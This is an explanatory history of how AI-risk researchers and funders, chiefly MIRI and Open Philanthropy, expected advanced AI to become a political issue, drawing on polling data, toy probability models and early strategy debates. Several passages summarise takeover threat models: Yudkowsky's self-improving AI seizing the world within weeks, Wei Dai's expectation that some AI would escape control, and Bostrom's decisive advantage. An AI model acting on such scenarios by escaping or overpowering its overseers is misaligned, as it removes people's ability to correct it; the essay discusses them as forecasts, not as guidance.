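# Forecasts of When Advanced AI Would Become a Mainstream Political Issue

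## What it means for AI to be a political issue, and how that can be forecast

Political salience is the amount of attention and priority that an issue gets in politics, as distinct from what people think about it. Artificial intelligence had little political salience until November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use. Years earlier, a small group of philanthropic funders and researchers had started preparing for AI far more capable than any that then existed, because they thought it might do catastrophic harm. Many of their plans required governments to act at some point, so they needed some view of when and why politicians and voters would begin to care about AI. Few of them spelled that view out, but much of it survives in their dated writings and decisions and can be compared with later events.

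A prediction that AI will become "a big political issue" is hard to check until someone specifies who must treat it as big. A senator might call a hearing on AI, a citizen might tell a pollster that AI is worrying, or a voter might pick a candidate because of AI, and any one of these can happen without the others.

### Elite attention, public concern and voter priority

Elite attention is the time and action that legislators, governments, senior officials and leading media give to an issue. It is close to what political scientists call the agenda, which John Kingdon defined as the subjects to which officials are "paying some serious attention" (quoted in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Agendas and Agenda Setting*). Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, notes that only some problems reach the agenda because attention and resources are limited, and that governments never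 adopt some of the policies that do reach it. Even so, the textbook chapter *Agenda-Setting* calls attention a necessary condition for action.

Researchers usually measure elite attention by counting hearings, bills or news articles. In *Studying Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson describe how two of them used congressional hearings and an index of magazine articles to follow nine issues, including nuclear power, pesticides and smoking, through the decades after the Second World War. That work grew into a project whose dataset, *Congressional Hearings* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2025), now covers every hearing since 1946. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* counts 5 AI-related witnesses before Congress in 2017 and 102 in 2025.

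A count of this kind shows that officials were discussing AI, but not which aspects of it they discussed. Industry's share of those witnesses rose from 13% to 37% over the same period. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff found that as the US policy agenda on AI emerged, policymakers paid attention mostly to economic and geopolitical events and indicators, and very little to ones that raised social or ethical concerns. Someone who expected Congress to take up AI, and was thinking of catastrophic risks, could therefore be right about the number of hearings but find that nearly all of them were about other subjects.

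Public concern is the share of people who tell pollsters they are worried about an issue when asked about it. People can say they are worried about any number of issues, so high concern is easier to reach than high voter priority, which is the share of people who rank an issue among the most important or vote on it. The standard measure of voter priority is the most-important-problem question, which Gallup regularly asks Americans: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" The question is open-ended, so respondents have to name the issue themselves.

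Climate change shows that many people can worry about an issue that very few name as the most important problem. In a survey of March 2–18, 2026, 44% of US adults said they worried a great deal about climate change and another 22% a fair amount, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S*. When Gallup asked for the most important problem over the same dates, fewer than 1% named the environment, pollution or climate change, while 28% named the government or poor leadership and 14% named immigration (trend table in Gallup, 2026). Respondents could name climate change alongside another problem, since Gallup accepts more than one answer from each person, and that month's answers add up to 133%. The climate figure was 1% in every month from April to September, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*.

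The form of the question accounts for part of this gap. In George Mason University's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), pollsters asked about global warming by name, and 49% of registered voters said it should be a high or very high priority for the president and Congress. *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011) found that a new version of the most-important-problem question brought out more concern about global warming and the environment than the traditional one. The word "today" in Gallup's question probably reduces mentions of any issue whose worst effects people expect in the future, and most of the harm that AI risk funders worried about was in the future.

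*On the Salience of Political Issues* (Wlezien, 2003) gives a deeper reason for the gap, using a simple model. Each person gives every issue a weight when judging politicians, which is the issue's importance, and the weights add up to 1. How much of a problem the issue is to that person is the distance between what they want on it and what policy or events have delivered. Importance multiplied by this distance gives how important a problem the issue is to them, and their most important problem is the issue with the largest product.

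For example, suppose a voter gives the economy a weight of 0.5, health care 0.3 and climate change 0.2, and that the distances are 4, 3 and 6. The products are 2.0, 0.9 and 1.2, so the voter tells Gallup "the economy". If the economy then improves and its distance falls to 2, its product drops to 1.0 and the voter answers "climate change", even though their opinion about the climate hasn't changed.

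Gallup's own data from 1945 to 2000 fit this. Wlezien found that combined mentions of economic and foreign problems moved almost exactly opposite to mentions of all other problems. Between 1973 and 2000, economic mentions rose when leading economic indicators got worse. Asking people for the most important "issue" instead of "problem" doesn't remove the difficulty. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found the two sets of answers strikingly similar and concluded that a good measure of importance "remains elusive".

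Forecasting whether AI will become a voting issue also requires forecasting inflation, immigration and war. Voters could become more worried about AI every year and still rank it at the bottom of their concerns because other problems worry them more. Gallup's published table has no separate line for AI; the nearest category, "Advancement of computers/technology", stood at 1% in September 2026.

Governments can make policy on an issue even when voters give it low priority. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper by campaigners who want the public to mobilise over AI, argues that elites and institutions then decide the outcome. (The paper uses "salience" only for how highly voters rank an issue, which is narrower than the usage here.) Small groups can also matter a lot. In an explainer for Good Authority (2024), the political scientists Alexander Kustov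 and James Dennison credit "issue publics", minorities who care intensely about one subject, with blocking US gun control measures that majorities support. A forecaster could therefore correctly predict whether Congress would act despite being badly wrong about voters.

### The forecasters

Most of the people whose expectations matter here worked on reducing extreme risks from AI. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe this field as an elite-led project built around a technical problem that drew relatively little public attention. They contrast it with climate change and animal welfare, which campaigners presented early on as social problems. The field began with two research groups: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 under another name, and the Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom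 founded at Oxford in 2005. Funding grew from 2015 onwards, much of it through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given sum or career.

The main funder was Open Philanthropy, a US foundation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Holden Karnofsky built up its AI risk programme from 2016, and by 2023 it had made $330 million in grants in the field. A loose group of strategists surrounded the foundation. Some worked for it, some worked at organisations it funded, and others wrote online for the same readers.

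Campos and Schiff note that many of this circle's strategies depend critically on predicting how other actors will behave once the risks have grown. The circle disagreed about how the risks would grow. Researchers at the two older institutes thought AI progress would likely accelerate sharply at some point, while the newer group around Open Philanthropy expected something more gradual. This matters for politics because a sudden jump might give governments almost nothing to react to beforehand, while gradual progress would give them years of increasingly strange products.

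Open Philanthropy planned around "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A capability forecast is a prediction of when AI systems will reach that level, or any other given level of ability. The field produced many of these forecasts and argued about them at length. A salience forecast is a prediction of when, or after what event, AI will reach a given level of political salience. Neither kind of forecast implies the other, because laboratories could make large advances that no legislator notices, and a scandal over a fairly weak system could stay on the front pages for a month.

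### Four kinds of salience forecast

Salience forecasts come in four kinds, and they differ in how easily anyone can check them. The examples are made up.

- A dated forecast gives a year or a period. "Congress will hold a hearing on catastrophic AI risk by 2025" is one, and in 2026 it is simply right or wrong.
- A capability-tied forecast makes attention wait for a level of ability: "politicians will take this seriously once AI can do most office work." It has no date until someone adds a capability forecast. It fails if attention arrives while AI is still well short of that level.
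- A trigger forecast names the event that will make AI salient, such as an accident, a product release or a warning from experts, and gives no date. It fails if something else does the job first. If nothing has happened yet, its author can always go on waiting.
- An unstated forecast shows up only in what people did. A funder who pays for ten-year academic programmes and hires no lobbyists is behaving as if politicians will stay uninterested for a while.

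Inferring a forecast from a funder's budget is guesswork. A funder with no lobbyists may have expected political interest any day but held back for fear that clumsy lobbying would do harm.

### Two models of when attention comes

Whether attention follows capability or a trigger makes quite a lot of difference, as a worked example shows. The example is illustrative and counts from the start of 2016. Its capability figure resembles one that Open Philanthropy published that year, and the other numbers are invented.

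Suppose there is a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, at a constant yearly rate. The chance in any single year is then 1 − 0.9^(1/20), or about 0.5%. Suppose also that politicians start paying attention only five years before transformative AI arrives, when it is clearly approaching. For them to be paying attention by the end of 2023, eight years into the period, transformative AI has to arrive within 13 years of the start. The chance of that is 1 − 0.9^(13/20), or about 7%.

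If attention instead comes from a trigger that has a 5% chance of happening each year, regardless of when transformative AI arrives, the chance of at least one trigger in eight years is 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34%.

Both cases use the same capability forecast, but the second probability is five times the first. To get 34% from the capability-tied model, a forecaster would have to put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at about 47%. Assuming that attention comes ten years ahead instead of five only raises the model's estimate from 7% to 9%. Someone who thought hard about AI timelines and assumed that politics would follow them would have thought political attention by 2023 very unlikely, mostly because of that assumption about politics.

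The two models also differ in what political attention implies about capability. In the capability-tied model, attention by assumption comes five years before transformative AI, so attention in 2023 implies transformative AI in 2028. In the trigger model, attention is almost no evidence about capability, and the chance of transformative AI in the following five years is still only about 2.6%. An observer who sees a burst of political interest could therefore conclude either that transformative AI is close or that attention never depended on it. Someone who gave the two models even odds in 2016 and then saw attention arrive by the end of 2023 should put about 84% on the trigger model.

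In practice, the yearly chance of a trigger would rise as AI systems improved, well before they became transformative, because an accident or a startling product requires AI capable enough to cause it. Both routes can also be open at once. If they are independent, the numbers above imply about a 38% chance of attention through either route by the end of 2023.

The models require different preparations because they place the political opening at different times and leave different amounts of time after it. A funder who believes the capability-tied model can leave politics alone for years and fund research and training first. Campaigning in 2016 is probably wasted under this model, and the time to start is when capability forecasts change. But there is only one opening, with five years left after it, so the experts and draft laws have to be ready by then.

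A funder who believes in the trigger model can't wait for that signal, because there won't be one. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity* explains Kingdon's view that three streams (problems, proposals and politics) have to come together before a "policy window" opens. The trigger supplies the problem at a time nobody chooses, and it is no use if the proposals are still two years from being finished. Early on, this funder wants usable drafts and people who know legislators, and has to keep both up to date.

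If AI becomes a political issue early, public attention could fade before transformative AI arrives. Kustov and Dennison give the example of covid-19, which became the top concern of voters worldwide and then gave way to economic worries after 2021 as the immediate crisis faded. If transformative AI is still decades away when the public takes an interest, that interest would be best used to create something that outlasts it, such as a regulator with its own staff and budget, or a law that requires developers to report what their systems can do.

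## Before 2015: would governments notice advanced AI in time?

The first people to work on AI risk mostly argued about how fast AI would improve once it neared human ability, and their expectations of governments depended on their answer. In the fast scenario, a small team builds an AI that improves itself within weeks or even hours, while in the slow one, AI visibly improves over many years and governments respond.

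### No time to react

In June 2011 Yudkowsky defended the fast scenario at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, against Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, published the transcript alongside the blog posts in which they had first argued about it in 2008. ("Foom" is their word for an AI rapidly improving its own abilities.)

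Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" for his scenario. In it, a team much like the AI projects of 2011 adds a few deep insights of its own to published research and writes an AI that can reprogram itself. Each new version is better at designing AI than the last, so it writes a better one still. The timescale came from Hanson, who described the machine in this scenario taking over the world "within a few weeks".

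Yudkowsky argued partly from speed. A laptop ran at about two billion cycles a second and a brain at about two hundred, so he imagined software that did the brain's work a million times faster and completed a year of thinking in 31 seconds. In the week a committee might take to arrange a hearing, such an AI would have about 19,000 years to think. He also argued from evolution. Chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas as humans but do no science, which suggested to him that one or two design improvements could put an AI far ahead of everyone else.

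In Yudkowsky's scenario, outsiders would get little warning. When an audience member asked whether the team would release anything before it had the machine that would take over the world, he replied that they weren't planning to have any windows in the basement. He was joking, but the scenario depends on one project getting far ahead of the others, and a project that publishes its insights helps the others catch up. In another passage, from *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, he expected the big change to come when "somebody builds a prototype" rather than when a large existing industry reached a certain quality, and a prototype is much harder for governments to watch than an industry.

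Hanson gave this a small chance, though he was glad that some people were working on it. In his view, a brain is powerful mainly because it holds so much content, much as New York is powerful because so many people do so many specific things there. A better-designed city in the desert wouldn't attract many of those people. He also noted that the first farmers and the first industrial regions never took over the whole world, because their neighbours copied them and traded with them. He expected machine intelligence to grow the same way, with many firms sharing standards and improvements.

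He allowed one exception. If engineers learned to copy a human brain into a computer, a copy would be useless until it was correct, at which point it would work as well as a person. Whoever finished first could then run many copies at once if computing was cheap by then, which he thought relatively unlikely.

An audience member asked whether government secrecy might concentrate AI development in one place. Yudkowsky was "not very afraid of the government", because governments had been so bad at basic AI research. Hanson agreed that governments often try to grab a technology too early, but thought secrecy could make sense in a total war. Both were discussing the state as a possible rival AI laboratory, not whether a legislature would step in to regulate an AI project in a basement.

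Yudkowsky came closer to that matter on October 27, 2013, at a meeting about MIRI's strategy. According to MIRI (2014), the others present were Karnofsky, Luke Muehlhauser (MIRI's executive director), Jacob Steinhardt (a graduate student in computer science) and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral biophysicist and now the head of the AI company Anthropic. In the edited transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky told them he would be "much more optimistic" about civilisation's chances if he expected a series of AI disasters, each somewhat bigger than the last, that people could plot on a chart. He didn't, because he thought the problems that mattered would begin only after an AI had started improving itself. (He returned to the subject of warning in a 2017 essay about fire alarms.)

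### Years of warning

Muehlhauser had written out the case for the slower scenario earlier in 2013, in *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?*, although he didn't believe it himself. He called it an "argument for hope" and credited its basic structure to Carl Shulman, who had written guest posts for the 2008 debate and didn't necessarily endorse the details. By "elites" he meant the world's leading decision-makers, in companies as well as governments. The argument goes like this:

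1. If visible signals come before AI, elites will probably take safety measures. They dealt effectively with asteroid risk and have put large resources into climate change. An AI disaster would also hit the decision-makers themselves, so selfishness favours action here in a way that it may not with the climate. And information keeps getting easier to find.
2. Visible signals will probably come before AI. New ideas often need years of tweaking, and performance in vision, speech, games and robotics has mostly improved smoothly. News that a machine has matched humans at some task changes people's perceptions, and such news should come faster as AI approaches. Researchers could also chart how well systems improve themselves, and a system that was good at this would probably need human-level ability anyway.
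3. So elites will probably take safety measures.
4. If they do, things will turn out fine. Leaders can find the best experts through simple rules, such as looking for Nobel prizes. The easiest AIs to build may be ones whose tendency to act is easy to adjust. Early AIs could help to make later ones safe, and arms races can be overcome.

Muehlhauser noted that this argument is rough and not deductively valid. Its probabilities also have to be multiplied. If, for illustration, there were a 90% chance of visible signals, an 80% chance that elites would then take safety measures, and a 70% chance that the measures would work, the chance of all three would be only about 50%.

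He raised three objections himself. Two were about what elites would do after a warning. He wrote that they often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and that their safety measures would probably be insufficient. The third was that there was a more than 10% chance of no visible signals at all. (One early reply quotes the figure as more than 15%, so he may have revised it.) Although "more than 10%" is only a lower limit, it is low for someone running the institute that Yudkowsky founded.

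The argument's weakest point as a forecast of political attention is the word "visible". The smooth curves in speech recognition and computer vision were visible to anyone who read the research, but hardly any legislators read it. For the first premise to hold, officials have to notice the signals, understand that they point to danger, and rank that danger above the rest of their work. The argument has no separate step for any of this, and it doesn't mention voters.

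In June 2013 Muehlhauser and two interns collected other people's opinions in *Elites and AI*. He said the opinions did not represent any particular group. The clearest version of the slow scenario came from Paul Christiano, a researcher who was also doing mathematical work with MIRI that year. In his "mainline" scenario, it becomes fairly clear some time in advance, "perhaps years", that AI able to compete broadly with humans will be available soon. As this becomes obvious, researchers move to more relevant work, and governments grow more concerned about social impacts and safety.

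Christiano was hopeful about what would follow because he expected the problems to arrive in order of difficulty. By the time people faced a harder problem in controlling AI, they would already have dealt with a slightly easier one, where failure had done only slightly less damage. This is nearly the chart of growing disasters that Yudkowsky didn't expect to see, so their disagreement about politics resulted from a disagreement about how AI would develop.

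At the October meeting, Yudkowsky doubted a related theory that although nobody took the danger seriously yet, everyone would after a "watershed moment" when people agreed that AI was imminent. Amodei said he had offered that theory too. Karnofsky thought it might be true but didn't want to rely on it, since MIRI could already do a lot of good by raising the issue's profile among the right academics.

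### After governments notice

Several people in Muehlhauser's collection expected governments to notice AI but were still pessimistic. The cryptographer Wei Dai described what he called a relatively optimistic scenario, in which AI's abilities and safety both progressed steadily. Even then, he thought, some AI would eventually become intelligent enough to escape control. He allowed for a "last-minute scramble by mainstream elites" to slow AI down and research ways of controlling it, but thought it would probably come too late. Dai and Christiano both described elites responding as powerful AI got close, but they differed over whether that would leave enough time.

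The economist James Miller worried instead that governments might pay close attention to AI for the wrong reason. In his example, the United States and China each choose whether to develop superhuman AI slowly or quickly. Going slowly is safer for everyone, but the United States is tempted to go quickly either way, to win if China goes slowly and to avoid losing if China goes quickly. China has the same incentive. Hanson replied that Miller's assumptions were extreme and unlikely, without explaining why. If Miller was right, a forecaster who correctly predicted a surge of elite attention could still be wrong to find it reassuring.

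Anna Salamon, a MIRI researcher, thought the incentives were better with AI than with the atomic bomb. She argued that somebody would have profited if Germany had got the bomb first and taken over the world, but nobody would profit from an AI that killed everyone. She also thought AI was probably not close, which left more time to think.

Yudkowsky doubted that politicians could understand the danger from AI at all. At the October meeting he ranked dangers by how easy they are to grasp, from asteroids through global warming, engineered viruses and nanotechnology to AI. He said governments stopped understanding somewhere between the viruses and the nanotechnology. He could imagine well-known AI scientists getting money from politicians by promising help against terrorists, but he wasn't sure anyone could explain the problem of making AI safe to those politicians. He recalled that Albert Einstein's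 letter had got President Roosevelt to take the atomic bomb seriously, but thought such a letter would no longer work.

Karnofsky strongly disagreed. He argued that once people say a technology has military or national security implications, it is "not that hard to get powerful people to back you up". Amodei added that NASA took asteroids seriously although the yearly risk was something like one in ten million, and that the US defence research agency DARPA had once declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns. Both are fair examples of officials acting on unlikely or unfamiliar dangers, but in each case a specialised agency was acting within its own field. In 2013 no agency had a comparable responsibility for advanced AI.

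### A search for precedents

MIRI tried to get beyond intuition by looking at how policy-makers had handled earlier dangers. It gave the job to Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, and promised in advance to publish the whole email exchange. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* presents the initial findings. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities.)

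Sinick and Muehlhauser first listed six features that would make a historical case resemble AGI:

- The threat arrives at a somewhat unpredictable time.
- The world has very little experience with it.
- A good outcome may require difficult global coordination.
- Adequate preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance.
- Policy-makers have strong personal incentives to solve the problem.
- Failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit people everywhere.

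Most of the cases were a poor match for AI. They set climate change aside because they expected it to do far less damage than AI, and mainly to poor people in poor countries, which gave policy-makers less reason to fear for themselves. Solar storms that damage satellites and power grids were too small a threat. Even the highest estimate of their cost, $30 billion a year, came to $1.5 trillion over fifty years, while the 2008 financial crisis cost Americans alone about $13 trillion. Smallpox had been killing people for millennia before anyone tried to eradicate it, so the threat was already familiar.

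The financial crisis was the most useful case. It hurt a very broad range of people, including many in power, who still failed to foresee and prevent it. Senior officials had dismissed Brooksley Born's warnings about excessive borrowing, and no existing agency was responsible for some of the risks. Sinick called this a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers would deal with AI successfully. His concession carries some weight because he was one of the optimists in Muehlhauser's collection, but he based it on a single book, by a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve.

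He had looked at the remaining cases even more briefly. Policy-makers may have acted surprisingly fast to protect the ozone layer, but he had summarised only the first hundred pages of a book about it. They seemed to have made many poor decisions in the Cuban missile crisis, and he reasoned that even a 1% risk of nuclear war would count against them, since their own lives were at stake. He warned readers not to take this guess too seriously. MIRI drew no confident conclusions and listed seven more subjects for study.

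The project was also badly designed for predicting when attention would come. Its six features describe the danger and the incentives around it, not how long policy-makers took to notice. MIRI had some of the necessary dates for climate change. People began to see it as a potential problem in the early 1970s, the UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990, and there was a strong scientific consensus by 2001. With similar dates for ten other dangers, MIRI could have estimated how long officials usually take to respond to scientists' warnings, and how often an accident or a scandal sped them up. It could then have forecast political attention without guessing when AGI would arrive.

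### When the clock starts

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) covered both fast and slow AI takeoffs. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* places him with Yudkowsky among those who argued that a fast leap in intelligence was possible. According to *The Intelligence Explosion*, a blog summary of his ideas, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades. People would have time to adapt and regulate in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one the first superintelligent system might gain a decisive advantage before anyone could react.

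The same summary mentions a survey in which experts gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years, and a 75% chance that it would follow within thirty. On those figures, governments would have a 90% chance of getting at least two years after AI reached human level. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide, describes the chapter on takeoff as being about how fast a human-level AI might become superintelligent. Bostrom's categories therefore measure how long governments would have after AI had matched human beings. They don't indicate whether politicians would take an interest twenty years before that.

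None of the opinions that Muehlhauser collected gives a year. Christiano expected governments to become concerned perhaps years before human-level AI, and Dai expected elites to scramble at the last minute, so both forecasts are tied to AI capabilities. Yudkowsky came closest to giving a date when he said at the October meeting that the participants could discuss whether there might be "a great watershed event in 30 years". That would be 2043, but he mentioned it as other people's hope.

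Sinick came closest to forecasting that attention to AI's dangers could grow while AI was still weak. He wrote that information about these dangers was not very salient at the time of the Dartmouth conference, the 1956 workshop that launched the field, but that it had become more salient since, and he expected this to continue. He didn't say how fast, so the forecast is almost impossible to prove wrong.

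When Bostrom was writing a chapter on the ethics of AI, Yudkowsky suggested a hypothetical case in which a bank's software, forbidden to look at race, turned away black applicants by relying on something correlated with it. To his surprise, something very similar then happened. He told the October meeting about it to show how little effort developers put into making their systems understandable. It also shows how governments could come to notice AI early, though he didn't use it that way. Software that unfairly refuses loans needs nothing like human-level ability, and any legislator can understand the injustice.

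Famous people also voiced worries about advanced AI before it reached human level. Within about a year of Bostrom's book, Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had all done so publicly, possibly in part because of the book.

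## 2015 to 2022: what the main funder expected

When Open Philanthropy took up AI risk in 2015, it already had a general theory of political opportunity. GiveWell (2013), the charity evaluator from which the foundation grew, had described one approach to policy work, taken from an essay by Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt. A funder spends a decade or more building up organisations so that they are ready whenever the right political moment comes. Open Philanthropy later described its own work on US policy in much the same way. It found political opportunities hard to predict, so it stuck with causes for a long time and supported institutions that could use an opening when one came.

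A foundation that thinks this way can plan without forecasting when an issue will become politically prominent, but it still has to guess whether its institutions have three years to prepare or thirty. For AI, the foundation based that guess mostly on when it expected the technology to arrive.

### The 2015 report

Open Philanthropy first assessed the cause in a 2015 report, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The foundation's staff thought the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away. They saw this as an argument against getting involved, because other people might do the most important work once the risks became "more imminent and comprehensible", which would make early efforts redundant.

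This passing forecast ties attention to AI's capabilities. It assumes that the danger would become "imminent" and "comprehensible" at the same time, although people can picture a danger long before it is close. It doesn't specify who the "others" are, and they may have been computer scientists rather than officials.

The staff answered their own objection by citing a survey in which many researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do most human professions within ten years. They added that a mature field of safety research might take years to grow, and that some of the work would help address surveillance, autonomous weapons and unemployment in the meantime.

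They also asked whether funding the field could lead to premature regulation, and guessed that it would more likely do the opposite. They reasoned that careful policy work would make unneeded rules less likely, that governments might eventually regulate AI whatever funders did, and that visible safety research by computer scientists could make regulation seem less necessary. The report ended with six questions for further investigation. One was how imminent advanced AI was, but none was about when governments or the public would take an interest.

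### One sentence about awareness

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and the foundation relied on this capability forecast for years. He called the figure moderately robust, and was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more. In the survey he found most useful, researchers gave the year by which they saw a 10% chance of AI that could do most human professions. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, but he suspected that most of the answers were off the cuff. He put more weight on long discussions of the remaining technical obstacles with Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah, three young researchers who were also his friends. Two of the foundation's later leaders recalled that the estimate "felt very bold at the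 time" (Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*).

Karnofsky made his political forecast in a single sentence of *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a companion post with the same main title as the 2015 report. He expected that if transformative AI came very close, many people would be "intensely aware" of its benefits and risks, and would work to increase the benefits and reduce the risks.

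Karnofsky didn't define "very close" or "many people", so the forecast is hard to score. He predicted that people would be aware if transformative AI was near but made no prediction about awareness before then, so an early burst of attention wouldn't prove him wrong. Taken alone, the forecast supports only about a 10% chance of intense awareness by 2036, because he put the chance of transformative AI by then at at least 10%. A higher estimate would need some other reason for people to pay attention.

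In the same post, he wrote that the risks had received enough attention, some of it exaggerated, to make premature regulation "already a live risk". He expected attention to come at the end, when it was needed, but thought it might also come much earlier and do harm.

His forecast about awareness also affected his view of the danger. He thought a globally catastrophic accident was not very likely overall, and he said this estimate took into account the measures he expected people to take to prevent one. If people became aware only a few months before transformative AI, they would have less time for those measures, and his estimate of the risk should have been higher. He used similar reasoning to give less priority to unemployment caused by automation, because it would probably develop gradually, with chances to respond along the way, and already attracted somewhat more attention.

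### Why the funder kept quiet

Karnofsky thought publicity could lead journalists to describe the risks crudely, which he believed had already happened to some degree, and legislators to pass bad rules in response. He thought regulation in 2016 would probably be unhelpful, since existing AI did a lot of good and posed few risks, and rules might push research underground or abroad. He thought publicity could also turn AI researchers who opposed regulation, the people he most wanted to recruit, against any discussion of risk. He had asked 35 researchers outside his circle to talk and had spoken with 25.

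Together with his forecast, this made a fairly strong case for staying quiet. If people were going to notice transformative AI anyway once it was close, a publicity campaign in 2016 would only bring that attention forward and risk bad laws in the meantime. Karnofsky was wary even of paying people to study the misuse of AI, because they would have an incentive to attract as much attention as possible to their subject. He was more interested in institutions that could analyse whether and when governments should step in, even if those institutions argued against intervention for the foreseeable future.

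The weak point in Karnofsky's argument is the assumption that public attention could come late and still leave governments enough time to act. Legislatures can take years to write a law and set up an agency to enforce it. If "very close" meant two years, a government might not do anything useful in time, even if the public was intensely aware. Karnofsky didn't estimate how long governments would need.

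The foundation avoided publicity partly because political interest seemed too easy to stir up. Its low profile is therefore not evidence that it expected politicians to stay uninterested.

Open Philanthropy's restraint may also have affected the timing. In the earlier illustration, a 5% yearly chance of a trigger meant about a 34% chance over eight years. If a well-funded campaign had raised the yearly chance to 8%, the eight-year chance would have been about 49%. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder of similar size focused on these risks, apart from Elon Musk, who had moved on to OpenAI, then a new nonprofit laboratory. If Open Philanthropy had forecast political attention, it would therefore have been partly forecasting its own decisions. Karnofsky still had reservations in February 2023, when he wrote on his blog, Cold Takes, that he was "honestly nervous" about most ways governments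 could get involved (*How major governments can help with the most important century*).

### Other donors

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit in Boston, was less wary of reaching a wider audience. Musk gave it $10 million in 2015 to distribute to researchers, and Open Philanthropy added more. According to Open Philanthropy, the institute's call for proposals covered short courses for journalists, policymakers, philanthropists and other opinion leaders, as well as technical research. The institute received about 300 applications for a total of nearly $100 million.

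The institute also invited proposals for centres on AI policy. Applicants could study which policies were worth considering, how to judge them, and how AI development would unfold under each. None of these questions was about when governments would want to act. But the institute was paying to teach journalists and policymakers about AI in 2015, so it presumably thought some of them were ready to listen.

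Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was a major donor to MIRI and helped found the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. His support for these organisations shows that he took the danger of advanced AI seriously early on, but not when he expected politicians to do so.

### A forecaster for capability

In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017), Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme, gave the foundation's forecast as a greater than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. He used a fixed date so that the foundation wouldn't still be saying "20 years" every year. He described two possible worlds. In one, transformative AI comes somewhat by surprise and few people have spent their careers thinking about it. In the other, people who have made it their career have been criticising each other's work for years. Open Philanthropy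 wanted the second world and called its method "field building".

Dewey treated attention from powerful people as a danger. Once governments and companies noticed what AI might do, they could start an arms race or even a pre-emptive conflict, and developers in a race would spend less on safety. In 2013, James Miller had a similar worry about the United States and China. Dewey wanted professional strategists who could advise governments and companies "when it's most timely", but he admitted the foundation wasn't sure where to find them.

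He also mentioned that the foundation had gone back to check one of his guesses. Because interest in artificial general intelligence had grown, he had thought it quite possible that many more funders would enter the field within a year. They hadn't, at least not in large numbers.

In a 2018 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky said he didn't want transformative AI to catch everyone by surprise and force them to improvise. This is compatible with his sentence about intense awareness, because people can be intensely aware of something without knowing what to do about it. He also expected that if transformative AI looked close, the leading laboratories would probably be the experts everyone wanted to consult. This was one reason he thought OpenAI was in a special position. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI a large grant and had a seat on its board, which Karnofsky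 held.

The foundation was then advertising three specialist jobs in AI. The first was to compare technical research agendas, and the second to work out what countries might do if AI suddenly gave some of them an advantage. The third was to become the world's expert on when AI would gain particular abilities. Karnofsky wanted someone who knew the science of forecasting and could give honest probabilities, since he thought nobody had yet made this question their life's work. A contractor was also scoring old predictions that looked 10 to 30 years ahead, to see how accurate such forecasts usually were.

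The same methods would have worked on politics. A forecaster could have put probabilities on the number of congressional hearings in 2025, or on the share of Americans who would tell Gallup that AI was the country's main problem. None of the three jobs included such forecasts. In February 2022, Karnofsky's examples of the questions that most needed research were still about the technology: how hard it would be to align AI, and what its first transformative use would be (Karnofsky (2022), in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*).

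### A think tank in Washington

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that would advise the government. The foundation had by then given a little over $110 million to AI risk in total, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected*, so about half of it went to CSET.

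Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* gives the reasons for the grant, which Muehlhauser investigated after leaving MIRI and joining the foundation. The foundation expected more frequent demands for government action if AI research kept progressing quickly in the coming years. It thought funding decisions and regulations could then do a lot of good or harm, depending on details nobody could yet foresee, so officials would need good advice.

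The funder also thought the national security world cared too much about technological superiority. In this it followed *Technology Roulette*, a report in which Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, argued that being ahead doesn't protect a country from accidents. It trusted Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency and was well respected in Washington.

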